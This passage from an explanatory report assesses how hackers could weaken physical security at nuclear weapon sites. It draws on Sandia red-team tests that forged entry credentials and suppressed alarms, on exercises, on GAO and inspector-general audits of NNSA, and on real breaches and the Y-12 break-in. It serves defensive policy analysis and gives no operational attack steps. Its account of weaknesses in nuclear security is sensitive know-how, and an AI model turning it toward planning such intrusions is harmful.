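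That benefit depends on the zones being separate in practice. Evans and colleagues found that their invented site had a flat network, with no internal divisions, and that several of its systems shared an administrator password. They recommended fixing both. Dividing the network would have achieved much less if the same password still opened every part of it, or if one technician had access to all the zones. Alarm systems are also hard to divide because they cover the whole site, and their equipment may run through areas with different security levels.

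Adding zones can also create problems, because each new zone needs connections to others, and someone has to maintain controls on every connection. Putting many jobs on one large system reduces the number of boundaries but makes that system harder to protect. The IAEA expects designers to revise the design several times before they find a reasonable balance, checking each time that a change has not created a worse problem.

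Some backups can stay off the network. Evans and colleagues recommend enough layers of detection, delay and response that guards could stop an attack even without any electronic security measures.

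## What happened when researchers attacked protection systems in tests?

The simulation by Maccarone and colleagues assumed that the hackers had already succeeded. Another team at Sandia had earlier attacked a working protection system to test whether hackers could succeed.

### Three attacks on a former security system

*Potential Weaknesses in the Cyber Systems of High-Security Physical Protection Systems* (Clem, Atkins and colleagues, 2017) describes three demonstrations at a Sandia test site. Sandia built the site from the decommissioned security system of a former Category I facility, which held nuclear material requiring the strictest protection. The test site has working fences, sensors, cameras and door controls, and a central alarm station.

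Sandia National Laboratories' *Emulytics for Cyber-Enabled Physical Attack Scenarios* (2015), an interim report on the same project, aims to explore how hacking affects the performance of protection systems. Clem and colleagues had found that a "troubling number" of the people responsible for such systems thought isolation put the systems out of a hacker's reach. Others accepted the threat but did not know which attacks were credible, and they could not find out from the simulations then in use. The researchers therefore set up a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker to find weaknesses.

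In the first demonstration, a tester who started outside the protected area obtained an unauthorised entry credential and later used it to walk in. The attack required a laptop, free software and less than $400 of other equipment. The second demonstration achieved the same result against another manufacturer's access control software with less than $3,000 of additional equipment, but it also required an insider with brief access to the site. The testers did not change any settings beforehand to make either attack easier.

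In the third demonstration, the testers suppressed alarms. The sensors worked, but no alert reached the operators' screens, so nobody would have called out the guards. This attack took much more skill than the others because the testers had to alter the alarm software without disturbing its other functions.

The equipment was cheap enough that its cost would not stop a group that already had the skill. But the prices do not include the work of the specialists, who had a multiyear project and a site where nobody would arrest them.

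Clem and colleagues write that their demonstrations do not guarantee that systems in use elsewhere are vulnerable to the same attacks. Sandia specialists judged the test site representative of modern protection systems around the world, but they were assessing their own laboratory's site. The third test had no trained operators, guard patrols or video surveillance, any of which might have exposed the intruder. The team also assumed some steps, including the physical attack, instead of carrying them out. The researchers reply that anyone able to corrupt the alarm software would probably also target the cameras and distract the guards, which is reasonable but untested.

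All three attacks targeted detection. The team did not directly test the barriers or the guards' response, and the demonstrations ended at entry to the protected area, where a thief would still be outside the vault.

### The 2023 exercise

The next large test, on 17 May 2023, added guards. Security staff from Bruce Power, a Canadian nuclear power company, defended a mock reactor site at Sandia against a cyberattack followed by an armed intrusion. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia partners with other labs to bolster nuclear security* (2023) reports that about 100 people took part or watched. The defenders did not know when or where the intruders would come. To avoid disrupting the real alarm station, the organisers used software that showed the staff the symptoms of a cyberattack without altering the underlying system.

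Real attacks caused those symptoms. According to Maccarone and colleagues, an insider first bridged the air gap with cheap, widely available equipment. Then, in less than a week, three testers used very simple methods to develop attacks on the cameras, the door controls and the servers that ran the protection system.

The guards nevertheless stopped the intruders. Erdman, Rowland and colleagues (2023) report in *Canada-US Blended Cyber-Physical Security Exercise* that the physical security staff recognised the threat about 75 minutes before the cybersecurity staff did, although neither group knew the cause. The cybersecurity staff saw an alert about an "unusual account login", which sounded routine, and wanted more evidence before declaring an incident. The physical security staff described the same problem as possible unauthorised access to the protected area and began taking precautions.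 They had been trained to assume that attackers were targeting the site.

The two Sandia reports draw rather different lessons from that day, though one researcher, Andrew Hahn, worked on both. Maccarone and colleagues write that the defenders "struggled to cope" and conclude that nuclear facilities are not prepared for blended attacks. Erdman and colleagues call the physical response sufficient to defend against the attack. These judgments are compatible if the first is about the computers and the second about the guards. The testers took over the protection system quickly, and people who distrusted its output made up for the loss.

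However, relying on the guards' success would be unwise. Erdman and colleagues call their results anecdotal because they ran only one scenario. They compressed it into a few hours, but an attack on a sensitive network would normally take much longer. The attackers followed a script that the defenders could not change. An actor played the engineer whom the staff consulted, and he already knew what they should decide. The staff also knew they were in an exercise, which must have made them more suspicious than on an ordinary working day.

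### Games on invented reactors

Since then, Sandia has mostly used tabletop exercises, in which specialists play out an attack on a model of a site. In a September 2025 report, Evans and colleagues described the four games they ran on an invented reactor, all of which the defenders won. The attackers wanted to release radioactive material, not to steal anything. Each side had about an hour to plan, and a team of referees decided whether the attackers were capable of the hack they proposed.

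They played one of the attacks twice. The first time, nobody was monitoring the protection system's network, and the attackers killed a guard before they lost. The second time, a team monitoring the network noticed unusual activity and warned the guards. The hack failed, and the defenders stopped the attackers at the outer fence without losing anyone. This suggests that monitoring can save lives even when it doesn't change who wins, but a single replay with specialists who had already seen the attack can't show how often monitoring would work.

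In the fourth game, the attackers had more resources than the site's design basis threat allowed for, including an explosive drone and an active insider. The defenders won again but lost six people.

Later games went less well for the defenders. *Cyber-Physical Attack* (Hahn, 2026) presented results for three reactor designs, each facing five armed attackers, a hacker and an insider. The hacks could blind the cameras, stop the badge-controlled doors from delaying anyone, or disable detection at the perimeter. The players tried them one at a time and in combination.

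With one design, the outcome depended on which of the three systems the attackers disabled by hacking. The defenders won all three games in which the attackers disabled only one system, though in two of them the attackers reached their target first. The attackers won two of the three games in which they disabled two systems, and they also won when they disabled all three. The result with two systems disabled resembles the harmful pair of failures in the 2025 simulation.

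At a second design, a very small reactor, the attackers could win without hacking under some of the rules the guards followed, and hacking improved their chances. At the third, a conventional design, they lost even if they entered the building unseen, because their task took about 83 minutes and the guards were well protected. That delay did not depend on a computer, and it was enough to make up for a total failure of detection.

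*Cyber-Physical Blended Attacks* (Moosir, 2024) also found that detection was not always the most important factor. In a computer model of another small reactor site, losing sensors had the least effect, and losing powered vehicle barriers and remotely operated weapons had the most. This seems to contradict the 2025 simulation, in which losing detection was enough to defeat the defenders. Timing probably explains much of the difference, because the hack in Moosir's model came during the physical assault, when the guards had less use for a first warning.

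None of these results applies directly to nuclear weapons, because the exercises involved civil or invented sites and most concerned sabotage. Thieves would also have to get out, but they might need less time at the target than saboteurs breaking into a reactor, so defenders might not have the 80 minutes that saved the conventional design.

### Is isolation enough?

The demonstrations and the 2023 exercise seriously undermine the belief that a protection system is safe because it has no internet connection. Clem and colleagues conclude that isolation is at best a layer that prevents accidental connections and at worst "a dangerous assumption". Their first demonstration is the strongest evidence against that belief because it needed no insider. The second demonstration and the 2023 exercise did require an insider's help, but such help is plausible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Modernizing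 IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) points out that insiders were involved in nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known.

Isolation can also weaken a network from the inside. Maccarone and colleagues note that isolated protection systems often miss timely software updates and have no internal divisions, so a hacker who gets in meets little resistance. This helps explain why three people needed less than a week. Maccarone and colleagues also cite two spying programs, discovered after Stuxnet, as evidence that attackers are getting better at crossing air gaps.

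In all the tests, attackers had to be near the site, recruit or deceive someone inside it, or corrupt something the site would bring in. Isolation forced them into these riskier approaches, each of which gives defenders a chance to notice them. It also shut out the many hackers who work only over the internet. Calling an air gap "at best a layer that prevents accidental connections" is therefore a stronger claim than the tests support. An air gap is worth having, as long as the site protects the computers behind it as if someone might cross it.

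It is hard to tell from public information whether a weapon storage site would do better than the test site. The second demonstration and the 2023 exercise both relied on an insider handling equipment unobserved. At its most sensitive sites, the Energy Department bars technicians from opening protection equipment alone, which would make this harder. Weapon sites probably also have more guards than a power station, and guards saved the defenders in 2023. Clem and colleagues call the weaknesses behind their first attack "low-hanging fruit", and a well-run site may already have fixed them.

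There are also reasons to fear the opposite. Secrecy keeps out most of the independent researchers who find flaws in ordinary products. Operators who strongly believe their site is isolated may put off updates for years. The only public evidence cited here that directly concerns US nuclear weapons sites dates from 2011, when the National Research Council doubted that the attack scenarios NNSA used to design and test its security were adequate. It also warned that the Energy Department's emphasis on some security measures over others could leave hidden vulnerabilities. The department has since rewritten its rules, and the government may run tests like Sandia's on weapon sites in secret.

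### Deciding what to protect, and against whom

The IAEA's *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* (2021), the most widely used official advice, does not assume that isolation works. It recommends that operators list the functions that security depends on and the computers that perform them. For each computer, they should then work out the worst that could happen if an attacker controlled it, ignoring any protection it already has. This includes equipment that connects only now and then, such as a maintenance laptop or a testing device, which matters for an air gap because such equipment regularly crosses it.

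The IAEA advises operators to treat a device very strictly, or keep it out altogether, until they have assessed it. It also recommends several layers of defence, arranged so that no single failure defeats more than one. The layers should differ, because a single flaw could open them all if they relied on the same product. The agency's more technical companion volume, *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021), contains the scheme of security levels and zones.

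Following this advice takes a lot of expert time for as long as the system is in use. Varied layers are also harder to understand and maintain, and the IAEA warns that complexity creates vulnerabilities. The guidance isn't binding and covers nuclear material and facilities, not weapons, so a nuclear-armed state would have to choose to apply it to a weapons storage site.

Another remedy is to include cyberattack in the design basis threat, the description of the attackers a site must be able to defend against. If that description leaves out hackers, a site can pass every test and still be easy to hack. The IAEA's 2011 recommendations already call for protecting security computers in line with the threat assessment or the design basis threat. The agency is now revising them for the first time in more than a decade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the IAEA's more detailed guides to set a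 minimum threat for the most sensitive material that includes a well-placed insider working with a modest group of trained, armed outsiders, as well as evolving threats such as hacking and drones. It also wants the recommendations to cover computer security throughout, because a separate chapter might make it look optional.

It is hard to decide how skilled a hacker to plan for. Hahn and his colleagues studied the effects of hacking because they could not estimate numerically how likely an attack was, or how likely it was to succeed. Planning for a weak hacker would leave a site exposed, while planning for a very strong one could commit every site to expensive defences against an attack that may never come. Any description of the hacker also goes out of date quickly, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends continuous threat analysis, which requires permanent staff and a way to pass sensitive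 warnings to the sites.

### Suppliers, updates and monitoring

The third Sandia demonstration showed that a site's own precautions are not enough if the site receives corrupted software from outside. Clem and colleagues write that there are ways to reduce this risk, but that these require the supplier's cooperation. A site can check that an update really came from the supplier and try it on a separate system before installing it.

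Nuclear regulators may have no authority over suppliers, in which case, the IAEA observes, contracts have to set the suppliers' duties. An operator that hands a system to a contractor remains responsible for protecting it. The people suppliers send need to be checked, as well as the software. The IAEA Bulletin (2023) gives the example of an attacker who compromises a supplier and falsifies a work order for a trusted technician, who could then do harm without knowing it.

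These checks cost money and take time, and a known flaw stays open while a site tests the update that repairs it. A site that installs updates immediately avoids this delay but risks installing a corrupted one. The Sandia tests give no figures for weighing these risks, but a site could test most updates slowly and use a faster procedure for urgent repairs.

Monitoring inside the isolated network is meant to catch anyone who gets past these checks. Many operators have seen little need for it because they believed no intruder could be inside. In Evans and colleagues' games, the lack of monitoring was one of the weaknesses that made the hacks effective, and adding it turned a hard win for the defenders into an easy one.

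The main cost of monitoring is staff. At the Canadian company, guards were on duty day and night, but the cybersecurity staff worked office hours from Monday to Friday. A 40-hour week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so keeping one monitoring post filled all the time takes more than four times as many staff hours. Software can do part of the work, but Erdman and colleagues caution that it takes extensive time and funding to develop and then has to be adjusted to the site. Their exercise also suggests that alerts should include what the event could mean for security, since a vague message delayed the staff. The monitoring system also needs protection because it is connected to everything it monitors.

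### Exercises and manual fallback

Blended red-team exercises, in which some testers attack the computers and others play armed intruders, are the most direct way to learn whether the other remedies work together. The 2023 exercise exposed problems that separate tests would probably have missed, such as the two security teams reacting at different speeds. In comments published by Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, Bruce Power said it had found several improvements that would have been difficult to identify without working inside the mock facility. While preparing the attacks, the researchers also discovered a previously undisclosed flaw in a piece of security equipment.

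Erdman and colleagues believe that theirs was the first exercise to build a full cyberattack into a mock armed assault. Planning started in October 2021, 19 months before the event. Forty-nine people from Sandia had a role, and more than 45 foreign partners took part or observed. The paper does not say how much the exercise cost. Sandia hopes that further work on its software will let far fewer people run such an exercise, perhaps eventually only one. Tabletop games are much cheaper and suit a site that wants to try many kinds of attack. However, they leave out the technology, so Erdman and colleagues consider them insufficient for finding out how quickly and reliably staff would respond.

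An exercise at a weapon site would be harder to run. The testers would need security clearances, and the site would have to keep its real protection at full strength while some of its staff took part in a mock attack. The site would also have to guard the list of weaknesses the testers found, because it would be valuable to a thief.

Manual fallback means being able to protect the site when the computers are down or nobody trusts them. Guards can check doors in person, add patrols, account for everyone on site and confirm identities without the badge system. Somebody must have the authority to stop relying on the computers, and the staff must have practised working without them. Trent Nelson, an IAEA computer security officer, advises in the IAEA Bulletin that sites settle roles and detailed procedures before an incident occurs.

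Barriers that work without a computer are another kind of fallback. Moosir recommends designing them in from the start, and warns that if a protection system depends on one component, a cyberattack on that component could make the whole system useless. These barriers are most expensive when a site has to add them to an existing building, and they slow down authorised staff every day.

Extra patrols are quick to start but expensive to keep up. In the 2023 exercise, physical security staff said an additional shift would let them stay on heightened alert for longer, but the exercise was too short to show how much longer or at what cost. A hacker could exploit this by causing repeated scares until the guards were tired or managers stopped paying for the extra shift. Cybersecurity staff would then need to find the intruder and restore a system the guards could trust.

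## What have audits and real breaches shown about nuclear weapon agencies?

The Sandia tests show what hackers could do to a protection system. Government auditors have examined how well NNSA and the rest of the Energy Department protect their own computers, which the tests did not cover. The audit findings mostly concern the laboratories and factories that design, build and repair nuclear weapons, but the armed forces store most of the weapons.

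### Warnings about military systems in general

The Defense Science Board, whose 2013 warning NTI later relied on, looked at military systems as a whole. It wanted the Pentagon to start by making sure that nuclear forces and their command system would still work after a major cyberattack. The board was concerned with whether the president could still use the weapons, not whether someone could steal one.

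In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's tests of weapon systems under development. From 2012 to 2017, testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all of them, often with simple tools. In one case, two testers got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Some of the officials in charge dismissed such results as unrealistic. GAO did not name the weapons, and it did not look closely at industrial control systems or contractors' facilities. The report is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon had neglected computer security in its weapons, but weak evidence about the security of the buildings that hold them.

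### GAO's audit of NNSA

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) covers NNSA and the seven contractors that run its eight laboratories and production sites. GAO considered three kinds of computing separately. Traditional IT includes office computers and the supercomputers that help design weapons. Operational technology at NNSA is mainly building controls and the equipment that makes and tests weapon parts. Nuclear weapons IT is the computing inside a warhead or bomb, or in equipment that connects to one.

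GAO then checked whether NNSA followed six basic practices drawn from federal guidance. The practices are to decide who is responsible for cyber risks, have a strategy for managing them, keep policies up to date, assess risks across the organisation, identify security measures that many systems can share, and plan how to monitor systems continuously. The table gives NNSA's results in spring 2022. "Under way" means that NNSA had begun relevant work but not finished it.

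| Practice | Traditional IT | Operational technology | Nuclear weapons IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Complete | Incomplete | Complete |
| Strategy | Complete | Incomplete | No action |
| Policies | About half done | Under way | Under way |
| Risk assessment | Complete | Under way | Under way |
| Shared measures | Complete | Incomplete | Under way |
| Monitoring plan | About half done | Incomplete | Under way |

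NNSA did best with traditional IT. Even there, it had not reviewed its main cybersecurity directive for nearly five years, although its own rules required a review every three years. Its monitoring plan left out four of the seven elements in the guidance, including the risk from suppliers. All seven contractors had up-to-date policies, risk assessments and shared security measures, but none had a complete monitoring plan, and two had addressed less than half of the guidance.

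GAO reached these results by reading documents and interviewing staff, without trying to break into anything, so a contractor whose plan scored poorly may still have been watching its network. The contractors at Kansas City and the Nevada site had the weakest monitoring plans, but they could show status reports from monitoring they were already doing. GAO replied that such work does not replace a strategy that sets out what to monitor and how often. That is a fair criticism of management, but an outsider can learn little from it about whether a hacker would have gone unnoticed. A contractor with a complete plan might also carry it out badly.

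The results for operational technology were the worst, and they matter most here because it includes sensors, locks and cameras. NNSA was managing this technology under rules written for office computers. Federal guidance advises against this because control engineers, rather than IT staff, often run such equipment, and it may lack basic features such as passwords, encryption and error logs. A site may then have to protect it in other ways, such as separating its network from others.

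NNSA had started a programme to deal with this in autumn 2018. Three years later, officials said it was still in its "inception" phase, and they had no overall plan for it. They blamed a lack of resources, but they had not written the business case that agencies normally use to ask for money. They told GAO they hoped its report would help them get more resources. The budget request covered only some of the needs they had identified for 2023, and it included one additional member of staff. Officials estimated that NNSA's sites had more than 200,000 pieces of such equipment, including about 46,000 at Kansas City.

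GAO also found that the contractors did not agree on who should check the subcontractors. NNSA relies on thousands of subcontractors, some of which supply computers, manufacturing equipment or parts that go into the weapons. Its directive requires the main contractors to make sure that subcontractors follow its cybersecurity rules. All seven wrote such rules into their subcontracts, but their practices after signing varied. The contractor at Sandia and the one shared by the Pantex and Y-12 plants either checked subcontractors frequently or were setting up a way to do so. Lawrence Livermore checked them once a year or at some other set interval.

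Three contractors did not think their contracts required them to check their subcontractors' security. Kansas City's representatives said that NNSA tightly controlled their budget and that they concentrated on protecting NNSA's systems, not the subcontractors'. Los Alamos asked for security plans and held follow-up interviews, but it could not afford to check every supplier, so it tried to prioritize those with access to classified networks or sensitive information. The Nevada site said that its subcontractors had to do sensitive work on the site's own computers, but it gave GAO no documents showing that NNSA had accepted this arrangement. GAO concluded that NNSA had "little assurance" that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information.

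A subcontractor's files could help someone plan a theft if they described equipment or work at a site. GAO was concerned with the security of the information and systems in general and did not examine that possibility. It did not report that anyone had used a subcontractor to reach a protection system.

### Counting the equipment at risk

Security staff need to know what equipment they have before they can protect it. GAO followed up on NNSA's inventory the next year, and its *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) found that the work had barely begun.

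Officials now thought there could be hundreds of thousands of operational technology systems. NNSA asked each site to identify the capability that mattered most to its mission and list the equipment it depended on, rather than list every system at once. At Y-12, a production plant in Tennessee, this was the equipment for making and certifying weapon materials and parts. Most sites then chose one system or component to assess, partly to learn the method. Each assessment began with a three-day event and could take up to a year.

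By May 2023, only the Nevada site had listed the systems that support its most important capability, assessed the risks to each and decided how to reduce them. Los Alamos and Y-12 had assessed selected equipment and identified some risks but no remedies. Four other sites had started this work, and Sandia had not.

It makes sense to start with the most important equipment, but at this rate the choice of what is important largely determines what gets attention for years. NNSA based its choice on its weapons mission, which is to maintain and modernise the stockpile. A site's alarms and door controls would have been covered early only if its managers saw them as part of the site's most important capability. GAO's examples of operational technology are a fire suppression system and a machine that prints polymer parts. The audit doesn't show whether alarm systems were still waiting for attention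 or were in better order than other equipment because they have their own security rules.

NNSA also had no inventory of the computing in its weapons, because it had not yet officially defined "nuclear weapons IT". But it already had detailed information on every component of every weapon, and officials had concluded from preliminary reviews of older designs that they contained little computing that was at risk. Newer weapons, which officials expected to start entering the stockpile after 2030, may contain more.

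More worryingly, four exercises in 2022 showed that NNSA had no realistic model of how an attacker might threaten its weapons through computers. In the exercises, specialists took a fictional weapon through its whole life to work out who was responsible for which risks. NNSA was developing such a model in 2023.

Allison Bawden, who directed the work, said in a GAO podcast that her team had not tried to estimate how likely a cyberattack on the weapons was. She advised planners to treat it as certain when deciding what to prepare for, because the consequences could be so serious, but this was not a forecast. Her examples of harm from attacks on manufacturing equipment were interrupted production and doubts about the quality of parts, and did not include theft.

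### What NNSA did about the recommendations

GAO made nine recommendations in 2022, and NNSA accepted them all. NNSA had not fully carried out any of them by May 2023, but by July 2026 GAO had closed all nine as implemented.

NNSA did most of this by issuing documents. It wrote a strategy for managing cyber risks to the weapons' own computing in September 2023, a business case for operational technology in February 2024, a new cybersecurity plan in May 2024, and the revised directive it had been promising since 2020 in September 2024. The directive covers traditional IT, operational technology and nuclear weapons IT. It also requires contractors to monitor their subcontractors continually and makes this part of their annual evaluation, which removes the excuse three of them had given.

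These are real improvements, but some of the recommendations were narrow. The one on operational technology required NNSA to work out what resources it needed for the six basic practices, but not to put them in place. NNSA did so, and added a way of monitoring such equipment to its budget planning. None of the nine recommendations required NNSA to finish its inventory, so their closure does not show how much of the equipment it has now listed.

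GAO also recommended outside checks of cybersecurity at contractors and subcontractors. When it explained why it had closed this recommendation, it described monitoring by the contractors themselves, under programmes that NNSA officials approve, and did not mention outside checks. GAO evidently considered this good enough, but if a contractor checks its subcontractors poorly, only NNSA's own staff are in a position to notice.

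### What the inspector general keeps finding

The DOE Office of Inspector General, the Energy Department's internal watchdog, examines the department's computer systems every year, and more directly than GAO did. Its evaluation for fiscal year 2024 covered unclassified systems, including NNSA's. The department had closed 19 of 63 earlier recommendations (30%), and the inspector general issued 79 new ones that year. Several sites had not effectively found or fixed known flaws in their software.

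The DOE Office of Inspector General reported the next year's results in *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), a letter to the department's managers. The letter contained 33 findings, 13 of them repeated from earlier years, and 73 recommendations. Problems with system access arose partly because managers had not recognised the risk of letting people keep access they did not need. Managers at two sites rejected nine of the recommendations, but the inspector general stood by them.

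The repeated findings are probably more informative than the total, which may partly reflect thorough testing. More than a third of the findings were repeats, which shows that the department is slow to fix problems it has already been told about. The public version omits which sites had these problems and how serious they were because the inspector general considered those details sensitive.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) is an audit by the accounting firm KPMG, and only a short summary of it is public. KPMG found eight areas that needed improvement and made 11 recommendations, all of which the department accepted. The department had no complete inventory of its information systems and had not fully set up a programme to monitor risks. Some of its contracts and policies were out of date,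 so they did not impose the latest federal requirements on contractors and subcontractors.

KPMG's findings seem to conflict with GAO's closed recommendations, which covered much the same subjects at NNSA. Both could be true, since KPMG looked at the whole Energy Department, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, and its public summary does not single out NNSA. NNSA may have fixed its own directive while the rest of the department fell behind. A new directive may also take years to change what happens at the sites.

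An older evaluation by the DOE Office of Inspector General found that a misconfigured firewall at one unnamed site gave some computers on the general network improper access to a network that supported an industrial control system. DOE allows sites to put their alarms on a segregated part of a shared network, and a similar mistake there would defeat the segregation. The control system may have run something harmless, such as heating, but the case shows that networks meant to be separate can be connected without anyone noticing until somebody tests them.

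### Fewer people to check the contractors

Contractors do most of the work at NNSA's sites, and fewer federal employees now oversee them. In October 2026, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* reported that the number of federal employees had fallen 11.9%, from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 to 1,755. Those who remain oversee about 70,000 contractor personnel, or roughly 40 each, during NNSA's heaviest workload since the Cold War.

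The decline followed a government-wide hiring freeze and an offer of paid leave to employees who agreed to resign. National security positions were exempt from the freeze, but *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), an article on Bureaucracy Times, a website that follows government agencies, cites GAO's report that NNSA hired only 35 people in a year when 256 left. NNSA laid nobody off. It was already short of staff before the decline. One of its own studies had estimated that it would need the equivalent of 2,369 full-time employees by fiscal year 2026.

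The cuts led NNSA to reduce its oversight of the physical security of nuclear material, as *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) also reported. NNSA's local branches, called field offices, check that the contractors at each site meet their contract requirements. According to Bureaucracy Times, one field office, which GAO did not name, lost about 40% of the staff who oversaw nuclear material security.

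These employees oversee contractors rather than guard gates, so the danger from their departure builds slowly. NNSA is less likely to question a contractor that puts off repairing a camera or leaves an unnecessary badge active. The 40% figure could also describe a handful of people at a small office. But the Energy Department's own rules are the main source for how its alarms and vaults should work, and those rules are less effective when fewer people check whether anyone follows them.

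The cuts may weaken cybersecurity in the same way. To address the problem with subcontractors, GAO called for contractors to monitor them and for NNSA to evaluate that monitoring, which takes federal staff with the right knowledge. NNSA officials told GAO that they hoped to make up for the losses with technology and AI, but that a lack of staff expertise and restrictions on using AI with classified information limited how much it could help.

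### Hackers who got in

Audits can only identify weaknesses that someone might exploit. Since 2020, hackers have broken into networks belonging to NNSA or its contractors several times.

The best known breach began at SolarWinds, a Texas company that made network management software. According to GAO, hackers broke into the company's network as early as January 2019. Many federal agencies used its software, which let the hackers into several of their networks. The US government later identified the hackers as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service.

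The Energy Department was among the victims. In December 2020 it said its investigation had so far found the malicious software only on business networks, and that the department's essential national security work, including NNSA's, was unaffected. Politico reported that officials had found suspicious activity at several parts of the department, including Sandia, Los Alamos and NNSA's Office of Secure Transportation, which moves nuclear weapons and materials around the country. That office has the clearest connection with theft of any in this account. Boulanin and Ogilvie-White had suggested in 2014 that hackers might look for transport schedules in order to steal a warhead. But suspicious activity on an office's network does not mean anyone read its schedules, and the Russian state, which has thousands of nuclear weapons, has little reason to steal one.

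In a smaller case in May 2021, criminals attacked an NNSA subcontractor, the research company Sol Oriens, with ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays. According to press accounts that GAO cites, invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects then appeared in public. The company said it had no indication that the attackers had obtained classified or critical security information. But invoices show who supplies what to whom, which could help an attacker choose which supplier to deceive or corrupt next.

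The July 2025 attack on NNSA exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. It was part of a wave of attacks on many organisations that ran SharePoint on their own servers. The Energy Department said that the attack had affected very few of its systems, largely because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaws. Bloomberg reported that the hackers were not known to have taken any sensitive or classified information from NNSA. Microsoft attributed much of the wave to groups based in China.

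In October 2025 CSO, a trade magazine for security managers, reported that foreign hackers had used the same flaws to enter the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. Accounts differed on whether the hackers were Chinese or Russian. The intrusion affected the plant's IT systems, and it was unclear whether the hackers could have reached the manufacturing equipment from there. This was the plant with 46,000 pieces of operational technology, and three years earlier its contractor had one of the weakest monitoring plans. Better monitoring might have shortened the hackers' stay without keeping them out, because a previously unknown flaw in widely used software can let hackers into a well-run network too.

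In all four cases the hackers entered through commercial software or an ordinary company, and the known effects were on business systems. Most public information about what the hackers did not reach comes from statements by the organisations they attacked, often made within days of the breach's discovery. Those statements may well be true, but investigators usually need much longer to rule out that an intruder looked at a file, and the results of later investigations seldom become public.

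The SharePoint attacks reveal little about a protection system with no internet connection, because hackers exploited the flaws remotely. The SolarWinds case is more relevant, since the hackers put malicious code into a software update that customers had good reason to trust. A technician could carry such an update into an isolated network, a danger that Sandia's third demonstration explored in 2017. The hackers would then have difficulty controlling their code from outside, but code that needed no further instructions could still do damage.

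### How far this applies to alarms and vaults

A weakness in an office network helps a thief mainly by exposing information, such as the staff details that worried Unal and Lewis, or maintenance orders that show which equipment is out of service. A thief could use this information without tampering with an alarm. Given the inspector general's repeated findings about unnecessary access and the intrusions since 2020, exposed information is the most credible way the known weaknesses could contribute to a theft.

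These findings are much weaker evidence that someone could silence the alarms. Different staff maintain the alarm systems under different rules, and the Energy Department requires sites to keep them separate from business traffic. The DOE Office of Inspector General has also reviewed them separately, in *Maintenance and Testing of Intrusion Detection and Alarm Systems* (2017), which dealt with the upkeep the department requires. Regular testing gives these systems an advantage over office networks, where a fault may go unnoticed for years. But a test showing that a sensor still triggers an alarm will not reveal a hacker who is waiting to suppress it later.

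Weaknesses in manufacturing equipment matter less for theft. A hacker who altered a machine at Kansas City might spoil a part, but the plant makes non-nuclear components, so nobody could steal a complete weapon there. Weapons today also contain very little computing, which is reassuring about sabotage but not about theft, because a thief doesn't need to hack a weapon to steal it.

Of NNSA's eight sites, the findings matter most for Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble, repair and take apart complete weapons. Its record is rather better than those of other sites. In 2022 the contractor for Pantex and Y-12 was the only one of the seven to have fully adopted five of the six basic practices in traditional IT, and one of two that checked subcontractors frequently or were arranging to do so. But GAO did not score any contractor on operational technology, and Pantex had not finished its first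 assessment of such equipment by May 2023.

The military holds most stored weapons, on bases with their own networks, guards and inspectors, so a poorly managed firewall at an Energy Department site is not evidence of one at an air base. But the military may also find it hard to identify all the equipment it needs to protect. NNSA had only eight sites, and its rules already required it to manage these risks, yet it spent years working out which equipment it had. The armed forces have to do the same for storage sites on bases that also serve many other purposes, and the list of computers on such a base would be at least as long.

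## Do guards notice when alarms fail?

A hacker who silences the alarms at a weapons store may still fail if the guards notice the silence and go to look. Audits can find a broken camera, but they seldom show how guards respond to it. The guards in Sandia's 2023 exercise noticed that something was wrong, but they knew it was an exercise. Three real incidents give better evidence, though none was a known cyberattack. In 2012 protesters broke into Y-12, the Tennessee plant that stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. In 2010 a fault cut contact with 50 US nuclear missiles. In 2007 armed men raided Pelindaba, a South African site that holds the uranium from the country's dismantled bombs.

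### The break-in at Y-12

Early on 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences at the Y-12 plant and reached the outside of the building that stores highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs. The plant's security budget that year was about $150 million. The main official account is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), published a month later.

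The alarms worked, and the guard force knew at once that several had gone off, but no officer went promptly to see why. One officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Another checked the area with a type of camera that the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the protesters even though the camera showed them getting through the barriers. The first officer to reach the protesters noticed them only when they walked up to the patrol vehicle to surrender. That officer then failed to secure the area, so a supervisor had to come and do it.

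This was not yet detection by the IAEA's definition, because nobody had judged the alarms to be real. A department review in May 2012 had found that the systems at Y-12 had a high probability of detecting intruders, and NNSA cited the review after the break-in. The inspector general did not dispute the finding but replied that the review had covered only the alarm system. A site with good sensors can evidently still miss intruders.

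Most of the failed equipment was for checking alarms. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone, but it was not working either. Staff did not know how long it had been broken, because their tests checked only that it was sending a signal. Pantex rated its cameras as critical, but Y-12 did not, so repairs at Y-12 could wait. The Energy Department required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours. A senior contractor official at Y-12 said the limit there was 5 to 10 days, but later called it a goal. The repair staff were also busy installing an $85 million security improvement programme, and the backlog grew.

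None of these failures involved hacking, but they would have helped a hacker. At a site where a camera can stay broken for half a year, staff have little chance of telling whether it was sabotaged or neglected.

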